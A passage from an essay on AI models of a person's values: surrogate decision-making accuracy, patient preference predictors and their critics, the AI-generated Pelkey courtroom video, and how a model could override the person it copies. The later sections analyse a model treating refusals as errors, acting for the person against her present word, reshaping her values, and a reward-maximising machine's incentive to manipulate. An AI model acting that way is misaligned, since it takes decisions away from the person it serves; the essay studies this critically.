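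A builder can measure whether a running model or a frozen copy stays closer to the person's values. Suppose Ana answers 100 yes-or-no questions about her priorities, and the new model gives the same answers. A year later, she has changed 9 answers and the running model has changed 12, including 4 that she also changed. The running model now differs from Ana on 13 answers: the 8 that only it changed and the 5 that only she changed. A frozen copy would differ from her on only 9. The running model stays closer than the frozen copy only if Ana has also made more than half of its changes, which here means at least 7 of the 12.

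Where the running model and the frozen one disagree, the builder can look up what prompted the change and ask Ana whether she would accept it as a reason. She might accept the chess as a reason but not the meetings. If she has died, he can still compare the two models, but he can't ask her which changes she would accept.

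## Deciding for a person who can no longer answer

Doctors often have to act for people they can't consult. Suppose a car hits Ana and leaves her in a coma. A ventilator can keep her alive, but her doctors doubt that she will ever talk or recognise anyone again. She left no instructions, and her sister has to decide whether to continue the treatment.

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* sets out the order of standards that many Western countries follow. If the patient wrote an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would accept or refuse, doctors should follow it. Otherwise her surrogate, usually a close relative, should make the decision she would have made (substituted judgment). If the surrogate knows too little about her preferences to do this, the surrogate should choose whatever is best for her (the best-interests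 standard). In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of the patients can make that decision themselves.

Substituted judgment can be a hard standard to follow. Ana's sister may want to keep her alive no matter what, but she should still refuse the ventilator if Ana would have refused it.

### Where the 68% figure comes from

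Relatives predict patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time, according to a review of 16 studies described in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). In each study, patients who could still decide for themselves said what they would want in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, the patient has had a major stroke and spent months in a coma on a breathing machine, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. Across the studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers to 151 scenarios. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life.

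Accuracy varies widely around the average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which the imagined patient has lost some mental capacity. Half of their results fall between 64% and 75%, but the lowest is 33% and the highest 100%. In one study from 1997, 60 surrogates averaged 63%, and accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. Ana's sister could therefore do much better or much worse than 68% on the decision she faces.

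Some of these errors may arise because surrogates consider what would be good for the patient as well as what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which relatives did better when researchers explicitly told them to use substituted judgment. It also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. When Ana's sister says that Ana would want the ventilator, she may partly mean that Ana should have it.

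The evidence is mixed on whether relatives predict a patient's wishes more accurately when the two have discussed them. Shalowitz and colleagues report that neither discussing treatment nor letting patients pick their own surrogate improved accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. But a 1994 study of 50 pairs found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and the surrogates in the 1997 study did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. Perhaps only structured conversations help.

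Raw accuracy also exaggerates how much relatives know about the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and relatives about treatment for an acute stroke. In the first scenario, patients could have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Relatives predicted 96% of the answers correctly, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who said yes for every patient would have scored 97.5%. Relatives identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

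The researchers corrected for this with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Patients and relatives each said yes 97.5% of the time, so by chance they would have agreed in 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1% of cases. They actually agreed in 96%, so kappa was (96 − 95.1) ÷ (100 − 95.1) ≈ 0.18, or 18% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Across all four scenarios, raw agreement averaged 76.5%, but kappa never exceeded 0.18.

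### Predicting from what similar people want

If relatives mostly get the easy cases right, a general rule might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tried one based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. They applied the rule to scenarios that earlier studies had put to patients and relatives. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and in the same scenarios relatives were right in 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68% probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.)

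The rule uses no information about the individual patient, so it gives Ana's sister the same answer as everyone else. It must be wrong about anyone with an unusual preference. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so the rule would be wrong about up to a quarter of them. Relatives might be more accurate than the rule for those people and less accurate for others, yet have the same average accuracy.

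In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor. They proposed asking a large, representative sample of the public what they would want in many medical situations, and recording each person's age, sex and other characteristics. An algorithm would learn how the characteristics relate to the answers, then estimate what a particular patient would want. Relatives could consider the estimate along with other information, or hospitals could use it instead of having relatives decide. People could choose between these arrangements in advance.

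*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported using a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many thought surrogates should choose how to make the decision, whatever the patient would have preferred. Some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

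### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Critics objected that a predictor of this kind judges Ana by her demographic group. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes the P4, a language model fine-tuned on text by or about the patient. Its training data could include medical records, emails, blog posts, browsing history and answers to questionnaires, with permission from the patient or, failing that, the surrogate. Builders could give medically relevant material more weight by training the model on it more often.

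The P4 is supposed to predict which treatment a patient would choose, how strong and how certain her preferences are, and how she would want others to decide for her, including how far she would want her family involved. If Ana would mildly prefer to stop treatment but cares a great deal about sparing her sister the decision, the second preference might matter more.

Earp and colleagues imagine a 26-year-old woman, S, who is still in a vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest damaged her brain. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted tube feeding to continue. A population-based predictor might show that most young women like her would refuse it, while a P4 might predict from her own writing that S would accept it. Whether any current model could detect such an exception would have to be tested, and the general accuracy studies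 give some reason for doubt.

### What the tests have found

Georg Starke and colleagues describe their Swiss study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), as the first proof of concept for a predictor built with machine learning. The predictor used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, chosen to represent the population. The predicted preferences were about resuscitation, according to the medical podcast Code & Cure. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, which the developers consider equal to or better than typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. That comparison is rough because the earlier studies of surrogates involved different people and questions. The participants were answering a survey, and nobody acted on the predictions.

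The Swiss predictor learned from survey data, so it doesn't show whether a language model could find a person's medical preferences in her messages. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) call it a "P4-like prototype" but acknowledge that its methods differ from those they propose and that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their proposal.

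Other researchers have given language models examples of a person's choices. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of the choices of 50 synthetic patients. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, but adding more hardly helped. Predictions were more accurate when the options differed more obviously. Synthetic patients are useful for testing whether a model can learn a pattern of choices from examples, but unlike real patients, they don't become frightened or change their minds.

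Real people's choices seem to be harder to predict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of how a respondent would allocate a donated kidney between patients, then asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted 82% of the decisions, or 76% when respondents could also be undecided, so the examples contained useful information about the individual that the language models failed to use. These respondents were deciding who should receive treatment, which draws on different values from deciding whether to accept treatment oneself.

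In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Foong and colleagues ran four workshops in which 15 people trained an agent that might one day speak for them in medical decisions. Participants entered preferences about their way of life, the goals of their care and the trade-offs they would accept. The system then recommended a choice, and participants revised their answers for the next round. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype.

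That is the highest figure in these tests, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. The group was small, and the system based its recommendations on what participants had just told it about closely related matters. The choice-blindness experiments also found that people can agree with answers that misrepresent them. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, one of the researchers says that the scenarios were simplified, that the sessions were one-off, and that the agent's apparent personalisation may have inflated participants' trust.

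| Study | Whose choices | Who or what predicted them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review described by Shalowitz and colleagues | 2,595 patients, imagined situations | Surrogates | 68% correct |
| Shalowitz and colleagues | Patients in a selection of published scenarios | One rule for everybody | 78.5% correct (surrogates 78.4%) |
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Machine learning | Up to 70.6% correct |
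| Cheng | 50 synthetic patients | GPT-4 | About 70% correct |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | Survey respondents allocating kidneys to others | Language models; a small neural network | Little gain from examples; 76–82% correct |
| *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* | 15 workshop participants, imagined situations | A language-model agent | 86.7% agreement |

None of these studies tests predictions against real choices by incapacitated patients, and Earp and colleagues (2026) explain why there is no straightforward way to do so. The patient can't confirm the prediction, and if treatment stops, she probably never will. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. They suggest studying people who are known to be close to losing capacity, and using only older data to predict what they say shortly before they lose it. This would at least test predictions against the views of people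 who may soon face the situation, rather than healthy people's guesses about what they would want in a coma.

Newer projects design their questions more carefully. NUS Medicine's P4, in Singapore, presents people with structured scenarios to learn how much they care about longevity, comfort, independence and not burdening others, and how those priorities change from case to case. It then shows which values led to each recommendation and points out inconsistencies. Dilemma Training, a 2026 system by Thiha and colleagues, also questions people about varied medical dilemmas. Such questions could reveal a preference that Ana's messages might never mention, such as that she would accept a year of painful treatment while her father is alive but not after his death.

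### Whether an accurate prediction respects the patient

Suppose a predictor became far more accurate than any relative. Some philosophers would still object to using it. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Respecting a patient's autonomy depends on how others reach a decision for her, and not only on which decision they reach.
2. To reach it in the right way, they must understand her reasons and apply them.
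3. Only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy.
4. A language model doesn't understand reasons and isn't an autonomous agent.
5. Therefore, a language model can't fully respect a patient's autonomy, however accurate it is.

Starke and Jox support premise 1 by pointing out that a decision can match the patient's preference by chance. If Ana's doctor decided by tossing a coin, he would not have respected her, even if the result matched what she would have chosen. A coin is unreliable, but people can also object to a method that is nearly always right. Someone might hate the thought of a hospital reading her private messages, even to give her the treatment she wanted. Earp and colleagues (2024) accept this point and answer that people should be free to refuse a P4 or to exclude some of their data from it.

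Premise 1 therefore seems true, but it doesn't always favour relatives. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still prioritised involving their families after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Other patients mainly want to spare their families the burden, and for them, using a predictor could be part of respecting their wishes.

Earp and colleagues argue against premise 2 by accusing their critics of a double standard. Suppose Ana told her sister that she would refuse a ventilator, without saying why. If her sister reports this to the doctors, nobody complains that the sister doesn't understand Ana's reasons. Patients themselves often can't explain their preferences.

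This reply is less persuasive than it looks, because Ana made the decision in the example and her sister only passed it on, whereas a prediction may concern a decision Ana never made. The fairer comparison is with a sister who has to guess, and we would normally expect her to have reasons based on what Ana cared about. If she said "I just have a feeling she'd refuse", the doctors would probably ask her to say more.

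Starke and Jox add that language models sometimes take contradictory positions depending on the wording of the question. Nobody would rely on a relative who favoured the ventilator when asked about "prolonging life" but opposed it when asked about "prolonging dying". Earp and colleagues (2026) reply that people are sensitive to wording too, and that only experiments can settle whether people or models are more so. A hospital could ask the model about the same decision in twenty ways and ignore its answers unless they agreed. Consistent answers would remove one of the best grounds for thinking that the model doesn't understand Ana's reasons, though they wouldn't show that it does.

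Premise 3 is the hardest to accept as it stands, because doctors respect Ana's autonomy by following her advance directive, even though the directive isn't an autonomous agent. The natural reply is that the doctors are the ones who respect her autonomy, and they use the directive only as information. But then they could use a predictor's output in the same way, and premise 4 would no longer matter much.

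Starke and Jox think that once a predictor had proved more accurate than relatives, no surrogate could realistically disregard it, so its predictions would in effect settle the decision. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises a similar concern, that relatives and clinicians might come to have a moral or even legal duty to follow it. They could then no longer rely on their own view of what was best for the patient. Relatives might feel responsible for a decision they weren't free to make, even though the tool was meant to relieve them.

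The danger depends on what the patient agreed to. If Ana had tried the predictor, decided she trusted it, and written that her sister should follow it, her sister would be deferring to Ana. Without that permission, which a prediction can't give, her sister would be deferring to a guess, and she should be free to reject it if she knows something missing from the model's data. Earp and colleagues (2024) also recommend showing how uncertain each prediction is, because a language model's answers can sound equally confident with or without good evidence.

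In *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, Daus (2025) worries instead that leaving the decision to AI would deprive both patients and surrogates of the chance to contemplate death, which he thinks helps people see which of their preferences matter most. This seems plausible for a model that reads someone's old emails without involving her, but less so for a system that asks her forty questions about how she would want to die.

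### Whether the records contain anything to find

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma. If the patient's digital footprint contains evidence of what she would want in this situation, the P4 is unnecessary, because relatives and doctors would do better to read that evidence themselves. If it doesn't, the P4 is unhelpful, because the model will fill the gap with patterns learned from other people. It may also be misleading, because it will still produce an answer in something like her voice.

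Suppose Ana watched a film about a man in a coma and then wrote to a friend, "if that's ever me, pull the plug". A model trained on her messages might learn that she would refuse a ventilator. Her sister would want to see that Ana wrote it at midnight, nine years ago, with a row of laughing emojis, but fine-tuning removes most of this context.

Marchegiani therefore proposes a patient preference retriever. It would search the patient's records for passages relevant to the decision and display them word for word, with the date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. Relatives and clinicians would then decide how much each passage counts.

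A defender of the P4 could answer that the two cases leave out indirect evidence. Perhaps Ana's messages never mention life support, but hundreds of them show that she dreads depending on other people, enjoys conversation more than anything else, and thinks her grandmother's last year was cruel. Each remark means little on its own, but together they would make it likely that she would refuse the ventilator. A model might weigh them better than an exhausted relative with a long list of quotations.

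Marchegiani would probably call most of this irrelevant, or say that connecting it with a ventilator relies on how other people behave. But Ana's sister also needs to know something about people in general to infer that someone who dreads dependence would dislike being on a ventilator for years. The inference is still personal because it starts from what Ana in particular cared about. So a good P4 could in principle be useful in the cases between Marchegiani's two.

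In practice, her argument is stronger than this reply makes it seem. Language models have so far been poor at combining scattered facts about one person, and the kidney study found the same even with directly relevant examples. A P4 might therefore give the average person's answer and present it as Ana's, and her family couldn't tell. The retriever avoids this by showing its evidence, but it could still miss the message about her grandmother, which doesn't mention ventilators. It also leaves the final inference to relatives, who have not been good at making it. No study has compared the P4 with the retriever.

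Earp and colleagues (2026) respond to doubts about accuracy by citing the two-hour interview study's figure of about 85%. Marchegiani replies that those models had the whole interview in their prompts, whereas a P4 would learn from training. A more important difference seems to be that almost nobody has left a comparable record of how they feel about dying.

### Using predictions to judge a patient's best interests

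The objection about impersonal data applies to claims about what Ana herself would have decided. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that predictors could be useful even if the objection is correct. When nobody knows what a patient would have chosen, as often happens in intensive care, doctors have to judge what is best for her. They may then use information about other people, and a predictor could make their judgments faster, more accurate and more consistent.

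If Ana had no family and no records, her doctors could reasonably ask how people in her condition usually feel about continued treatment. Weissglass and colleagues see this as a "safe harbour" in which developers could improve predictors and learn how well they work without claiming to speak for anyone. The proposal might even interest surrogates like the five who rejected a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

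The choice most people would make is imperfect evidence of what is good for them. For example, healthy people may underestimate how well they would adapt to a disability, and a predictor trained on their answers would repeat the mistake. As staff pass the result along, they may also gradually turn "most patients in her condition would decline this" into "she would decline this". A hospital could reduce that risk by recording which standard it applied and keeping the two statements separate.

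### Helping people to answer in advance

In *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice* (2026), Funer and Hempeler argue that following a patient's considered statement of her wishes respects her autonomy better than following even a very accurate prediction of them. They don't reject predictors for patients who have left no guidance, but they think enthusiasm for predictors has drawn attention away from a better use of AI, which is helping people plan their care and write directives while they still can.

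Asking people early gives them time to form a preference. *PreCare* (2025) reports interviews in which professionals who help patients in this way said that most patients hadn't considered their own view of the end of life before. If Ana has never thought about it, there may be no preference in her messages for a model to find. A conversation about how her grandmother died, and what she made of it, might lead her to form one. People construct preferences when asked, which is an advantage here because Ana can take her time, hear about the alternatives and change her mind.

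Earp and colleagues (2026) describe a suggestion that a P4 could draft a directive for the patient to correct and approve while she is well. That would give her a say over the predictions. But she might approve a prediction that is plausible but wrong, so she should answer the most important questions herself before seeing the P4's answers.

Prediction will still be necessary even with advance planning. Many people never write a directive, and Shalowitz and colleagues point out that even the most detailed one can't provide clear instructions for every situation. A directive that covers ventilators may not cover a new drug with a one-in-fifty chance of restoring speech. Patients with dementia may also express wishes that differ from what they wrote. When the directive doesn't cover a decision, Ana's stated reasons would be more useful than her choices alone. If she had written "no ventilator,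 because I couldn't bear not being able to talk to anyone", her sister could have used that reason when the doctors offered the drug.

### Christopher Pelkey's statement to the court

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey, with a copy of his voice, told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness and in a God who forgives.

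Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote those words, and her husband and a friend made the video. The technology supplied his face and voice, but no model had inferred from his messages or anything else that he would forgive his killer. The evidence that he would was Wales's knowledge of him, including his religious faith. She had also collected nearly fifty statements from others who had known him. The recording opened with a disclosure that AI had been used to recreate him.

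Wales acted as a surrogate should under substituted judgment. She had not forgiven Horcasitas, and she asked the judge for the maximum sentence, but she wrote a statement of forgiveness for her brother because she believed he would have felt differently. Her writing against her own wishes is some evidence that she was sincere, but not strong evidence that she was right, since relatives tend to remember the dead as better than they were, and forgiving one's killer is very admirable.

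The judge, Todd Lang, told the family that he loved the video. He said the forgiveness seemed genuine and reflected the character he had heard about that day. He observed that they had wanted the maximum sentence but had let Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it", acknowledging that the video reflected the family's judgment of what Pelkey would say. Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecution had requested, so the video doesn't seem to have made him lenient. The defence appealed, and its lawyer expected the higher court to consider whether Lang had relied on the video improperly.

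Even if Wales was right about her brother, he didn't forgive anyone in that courtroom. Forgiveness, like an apology, has to come from the person concerned. Wales could truthfully have told Horcasitas, "I think Chris would have forgiven you." Instead, a copy of Pelkey's voice in the video said "I believe in forgiveness," which is more moving but no better supported. If Wales had presented the prediction as her own, the judge would have had the same evidence of what her brother valued.

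## How a model could override the person it copies

Unlike Christopher Pelkey, who was dead when the video of him was made, a living person can contradict a model of herself, and somebody then has to decide which of them to follow. A model overrides the person it copies when someone, or the model itself, acts on the model's verdict over the person's own present verdict. A wrong prediction alone is not an override. If the model predicts that Ana wants a promotion, but she tells her manager no and the manager offers the job to someone else, the model hasn't overridden her, because the manager acted on her answer.

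An override could come about in at least four ways:

- **Her disagreement counts as an error.** Ana says no, the model concludes that she doesn't mean it, and it accepts the job. A reader who replied to Gwern imagined a model that deletes a project from its user's computer because it predicts that he will never finish it.
- **Other people deal with the model instead.** Ana's manager asks the model because it answers at once, and he never hears from her.
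- **The model's advice makes its predictions come true.** It tells Ana every week that her career matters most to her, and after a year she lives as if it did.
- **An earlier Ana outvotes the present one.** The model learned her values from messages she wrote at 35, and it goes on protecting them when she is 45 and has changed her mind.

The third case doesn't fit the definition well, because Ana's view matches the model's output by the time she decides, but it belongs here because the model caused that match.

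With personal models, only the second way has clearly happened, in a classroom where the stakes were low, and the other three are conjecture. The fourth already happens in medicine, where doctors follow documents that patients signed years earlier. The third is plausible because people in choice-blindness experiments readily defended views they never held.

### When the model is surer than she is

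Suppose the model is 90% sure that Ana wants the promotion, and she says she doesn't. How much her answer should change the model's estimate depends on how often her reports about what she wants are right.

If the model is well calibrated, then out of 1,000 occasions on which it is 90% sure that she wants something, she wants it on 900 and doesn't on the other 100. If her reports are right 95% of the time, she mistakenly says no on 45 of the 900 and correctly says no on 95 of the 100. So 45 of her 140 refusals are mistaken, and the chance that she really wants the promotion falls to 32%. If her reports are right only 80% of the time, 180 of her 260 refusals are mistaken, and the chance falls only to 69%.

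| How often Ana's reports are right | Chance that she wants the promotion after saying no |
|---|---|
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 32% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 70% | 79% |

One possible rule is to do whatever she more probably wants, given the evidence. Under this rule, the model accepts her refusal if her reports are 95% reliable, but overrules her if they are 80% reliable. In general, it overrules her whenever its confidence is higher than her reliability. In the 80% case, a yes would have raised the model's confidence to 97%, so it would have accepted the promotion whatever she said.

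The alternative is to follow what she says now, whatever the odds. In the 80% case, this goes against what she wants on 200 of the 1,000 occasions (180 mistaken refusals and 20 mistaken acceptances), while the rule that follows the evidence does so on only 100. But that rule also ignores all 260 of her refusals, including the 80 that were right.

Those figures make the evidence rule look too good, because they assume both percentages are accurate. If the model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the chance that it is right after her refusal is 37%, and it should have let the refusal stand. Such overconfidence would be unsurprising in a model whose information is mostly about what people in general want.

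Ana's reliability is even harder to establish. No record shows what she wants in the way a payslip shows her salary. The model's builder could count a report as wrong if she takes it back within a month, but she may have changed her mind. He might also mistakenly score her reports against the model's predictions. Suppose 95 of her first 100 reports are marked right and she then rejects the next 20 predictions. Her score drops to 95 out of 120, or 79%, and the model starts to overrule her because she has disagreed with it.

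The model could ask her again. If she says no a second time, and the two answers are independent, the 69% falls to 36%. But if she is deceiving herself, she will probably do it both times, so the second answer adds almost no information.

Another reason to give her word authority doesn't depend on its accuracy. When her manager offers her the job and she says "no", she is refusing it as well as reporting her state of mind. The refusal may be foolish, but it can't be judged by its accuracy, and it settles that she hasn't taken on the work. The model may still predict that she wants the promotion, and it can show her that prediction and the reasons for it, but it has no standing to accept the job for her.

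*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes a similar choice in terms of political representation. A delegate follows the preferences people express, while a trustee uses its own judgment about what serves them. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who gives up his judgment for their opinion betrays them. But Burke's constituents could vote him out, and in 1780 he withdrew from the Bristol election when he saw that he would lose. The case for trustees is much weaker if nobody can dismiss them.

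### A definition based on regret

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding by its results. They start with an example in which a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement, he buys the product, and the system concludes that he likes it. Since a person's policy includes what they do when manipulated, no one can tell from behaviour alone that anything went wrong.

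In their example, a machine has one decision to make. It can leave a person alone, or it can change her so that she perfectly pursues some goal of its choosing. Suppose the machine changes Ana so that she pursues only her career. At least three accounts fit everything she would do with and without the change:

1. She is rational throughout, and the change has given her new values, which she now pursues well.
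2. The change has taken away her rationality, but by coincidence it makes her do exactly what she now values.
3. Her values are the same as before, and the machine has forced her to act against them.

On their definition, an action overrides someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where what she does leads to high regret, meaning a large shortfall as measured by that function. Suppose a year with free Sundays is worth 10 to the original Ana and a year in the new job is worth 4. If the third account is right, her regret is 6. If the first is right, the job is now worth 10 to her, so her regret is zero and the machine has overridden nothing.

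The impossibility theorem implies that observation can't decide between these accounts. We need a normative assumption, such as that a goal doesn't become a person's own just because a machine installed it. Armstrong and Mindermann think any reasonable view would make the first account very improbable, and nobody would dispute this for brain surgery. It is less obvious for a year of daily conversation, since friends also change what we value by talking to us, and we don't usually say they have overridden us.

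The definition also has no natural zero, so a model can override someone by doing nothing. Leaving Ana alone with her habit of staying late counts as overriding her, because she does worse by her own values than she could, while taking control of her and making her pursue those values perfectly does not. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Under their definition, a model that flattered Ana into a job she will hate would override her even though she said yes, but one that ignored her refusal and turned out to be right would not. Defining override by her present verdict would count the ignored refusal but not the flattery, so a builder should check for override under both definitions.

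They also argue that a machine trying to maximise someone's expected reward will tend to override them. Suppose that by her real values Ana's life scores 50 out of a possible 100, which is the best anyone could do in her circumstances. The machine could give her a craving that is very easy to satisfy, such as for an empty inbox. This would hardly disturb the rest of her life, which would still score 49.8 by her real values. But if the craving were what she truly valued, her life would score 100. If the machine assigns even a 1% chance to that, the expected score is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8 = 50.3, which is higher than the 50 from leaving her alone.

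If the person is irrational, the machine doesn't need this trick, because it can gain by taking over and doing better than she would. Other researchers had argued that a robot that serves people well should sometimes disobey them when they are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument.

### Margo, and promises to a future self

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mysteries without keeping her place, kept painting much the same picture, and struck him as one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while she was well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He asked whether her doctors should give her antibiotics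 if she then caught pneumonia.

Dworkin thinks they should respect the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life as a whole go well. Margo can still enjoy experiences, but she can no longer judge what would make her life a good one. She made that judgment when she could, and Dworkin thinks respecting her autonomy means following it even if it conflicts with what she wants now.

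The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied to Dworkin in 1995. She doubts that most people care as much as he supposes about giving their lives an overall shape. The woman who signed the document also couldn't know what life as Margo would be like, and might have been surprised by how pleasant it was. If the disease has broken most of the psychological connections between her and Margo, she may even have been deciding for someone else. Dresser thinks doctors should attend to the patient in front of them, who has an interest in continuing a life she enjoys.

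A personal model built from Margo's letters would make this conflict more vivid, because it could refuse the antibiotics in her old voice and argue with anyone who wanted to give them. But Dworkin's argument gives such a model only limited support, because it gives authority to a decision Margo made, and a model could only predict what she would have decided. He also holds that an earlier decision stands only if the person didn't change her mind while she was still in charge of her life. Ana is still in charge of hers at 45, so even Dworkin would side with her if her model defended what she valued at 35 against what she says today.

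People sometimes want their earlier decisions to override their later ones. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and ordered them to ignore him if he begged for release. In psychiatry, a person who has recurrent episodes of mania, for example, can use a Ulysses contract to ask doctors in advance to treat her during the next one even if she refuses at the time. This is the strongest case for acting against what a person says now, because she authorised it, knew from experience what she was guarding against, and can revise the arrangement when she is well.

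Ana could make a mild version by instructing her model to hold any "yes" she gives her manager in a corridor for 48 hours before sending a confirmation. After that, the model would follow whatever she decides. Anyone can tell whether 48 hours have passed, but if she had written "overrule me when I'm not myself", the model would have to judge when she was herself, and it could treat any disagreement as a reason to take over. The model also couldn't bind her just because it predicted that she would have signed such an instruction. She would have to give the instruction herself, as Ulysses did when he ordered his crew to tie him up.

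### Following the present person or the settled one

Most changes of mind don't involve dementia or mania, and no document records when they happen. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, Lang (2025) calls the difficulty this creates for personalised AI advisers the Anchoring Problem. He imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they aspire to be, and gives the advice it predicts will bring the user closer to being that person.

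Suppose a lapsed vegetarian is staying with a family who have cooked meat for him, and he asks an adviser whether to eat it. The adviser reminds him of his vegetarian ideal, and he says he doesn't hold it. The adviser may have misunderstood him, he may have changed, or he may still hold the ideal and be disowning it because he wants to eat the meat. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values he started with, so it will sometimes reject a real change. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever he says now, so it will sometimes mistake an excuse for a change in his values.

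If the user is honest and knows himself, "I never believed that" points to a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" points to a change. Someone making excuses could say either. Feeling that he has betrayed himself is some evidence that he still holds the old value, but Lang warns that it isn't conclusive. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, even though he is right to help him.

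Lang's solution is for the adviser to reason with the user. It asks what has changed, points out discrepancies between what the user says and does, and expects a fuller explanation for an abrupt, major change than for a small one. The user has to defend only the claim that he now holds the new value, not the value itself. The adviser can't veto his decision, but it doesn't revise its model of him until he has given it enough reason, and it waits if the evidence is unclear.

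This seems right for a model that only gives advice, since it can follow the evidence in deciding what to believe and leave the decision to the user. But suppose Ana's model also acts for her by turning down Sunday invitations, and she tells it she no longer wants to keep Sundays free. If it won't revise its picture of her until she persuades it, it will keep declining invitations in her name. Lang admits that people can't always say why their values have changed, so this would be hardest on those who are bad at explaining themselves. Ana's builder can avoid the problem by requiring the model to follow her new instruction at once, even if it hasn't yet revised its picture of her.

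Lang calls the third route the interference problem. He thinks the danger is greatest for isolated or impressionable people who constantly consult the adviser and assume it knows them better than they know themselves. He suggests that advisers should by default make only factual claims and state them in the least biasing way. He also observes that advertisers, friends and family already influence our values. A reader who replied to Gwern thought a personal model would have far more influence than ordinary friends or coaches because it would always be there.

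Accuracy scores can hide a model's influence on the person it copies. Suppose the model correctly predicts 70 out of 100 of Ana's choices in its first year and 85 out of 100 in its second. It may have learned more about her, or she may have become more like its description. The model's builder could test this by withholding a random half of the predictions from her. If accuracy rises only for choices where she saw the prediction beforehand, the model is probably changing her.

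### When others deal with the model

The cognitive neuroscientist Sarah Baldeo built a chatbot version of herself for her 15-year-old son to consult while she travelled for work. She gave it screenshots of their text messages and documents about her beliefs and household rules. According to Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026), based on her interview with Business Insider, her son asked the chatbot how to persuade her to let him visit a Chicago coffee house. It began by telling him that she "very much values new experiences" and advised him on how to phrase the request. She said afterwards that she had been manipulated with her own reasoning.

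This is one mother's cheerful account, and the clone didn't override her because her son still had to ask her. It would have if he had taken its approval as permission. The story also shows that a good model of someone's values can help people who want something from them. A salesman with access to Ana's model could test a hundred pitches on it before calling her.

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a Stanford class that went further. Andrew Hall's thirty students trained agents to vote for them. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would be used as a test. They then talked to an agent about their views, and the system stored what it learned in a file that was added to the agent's prompt. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.

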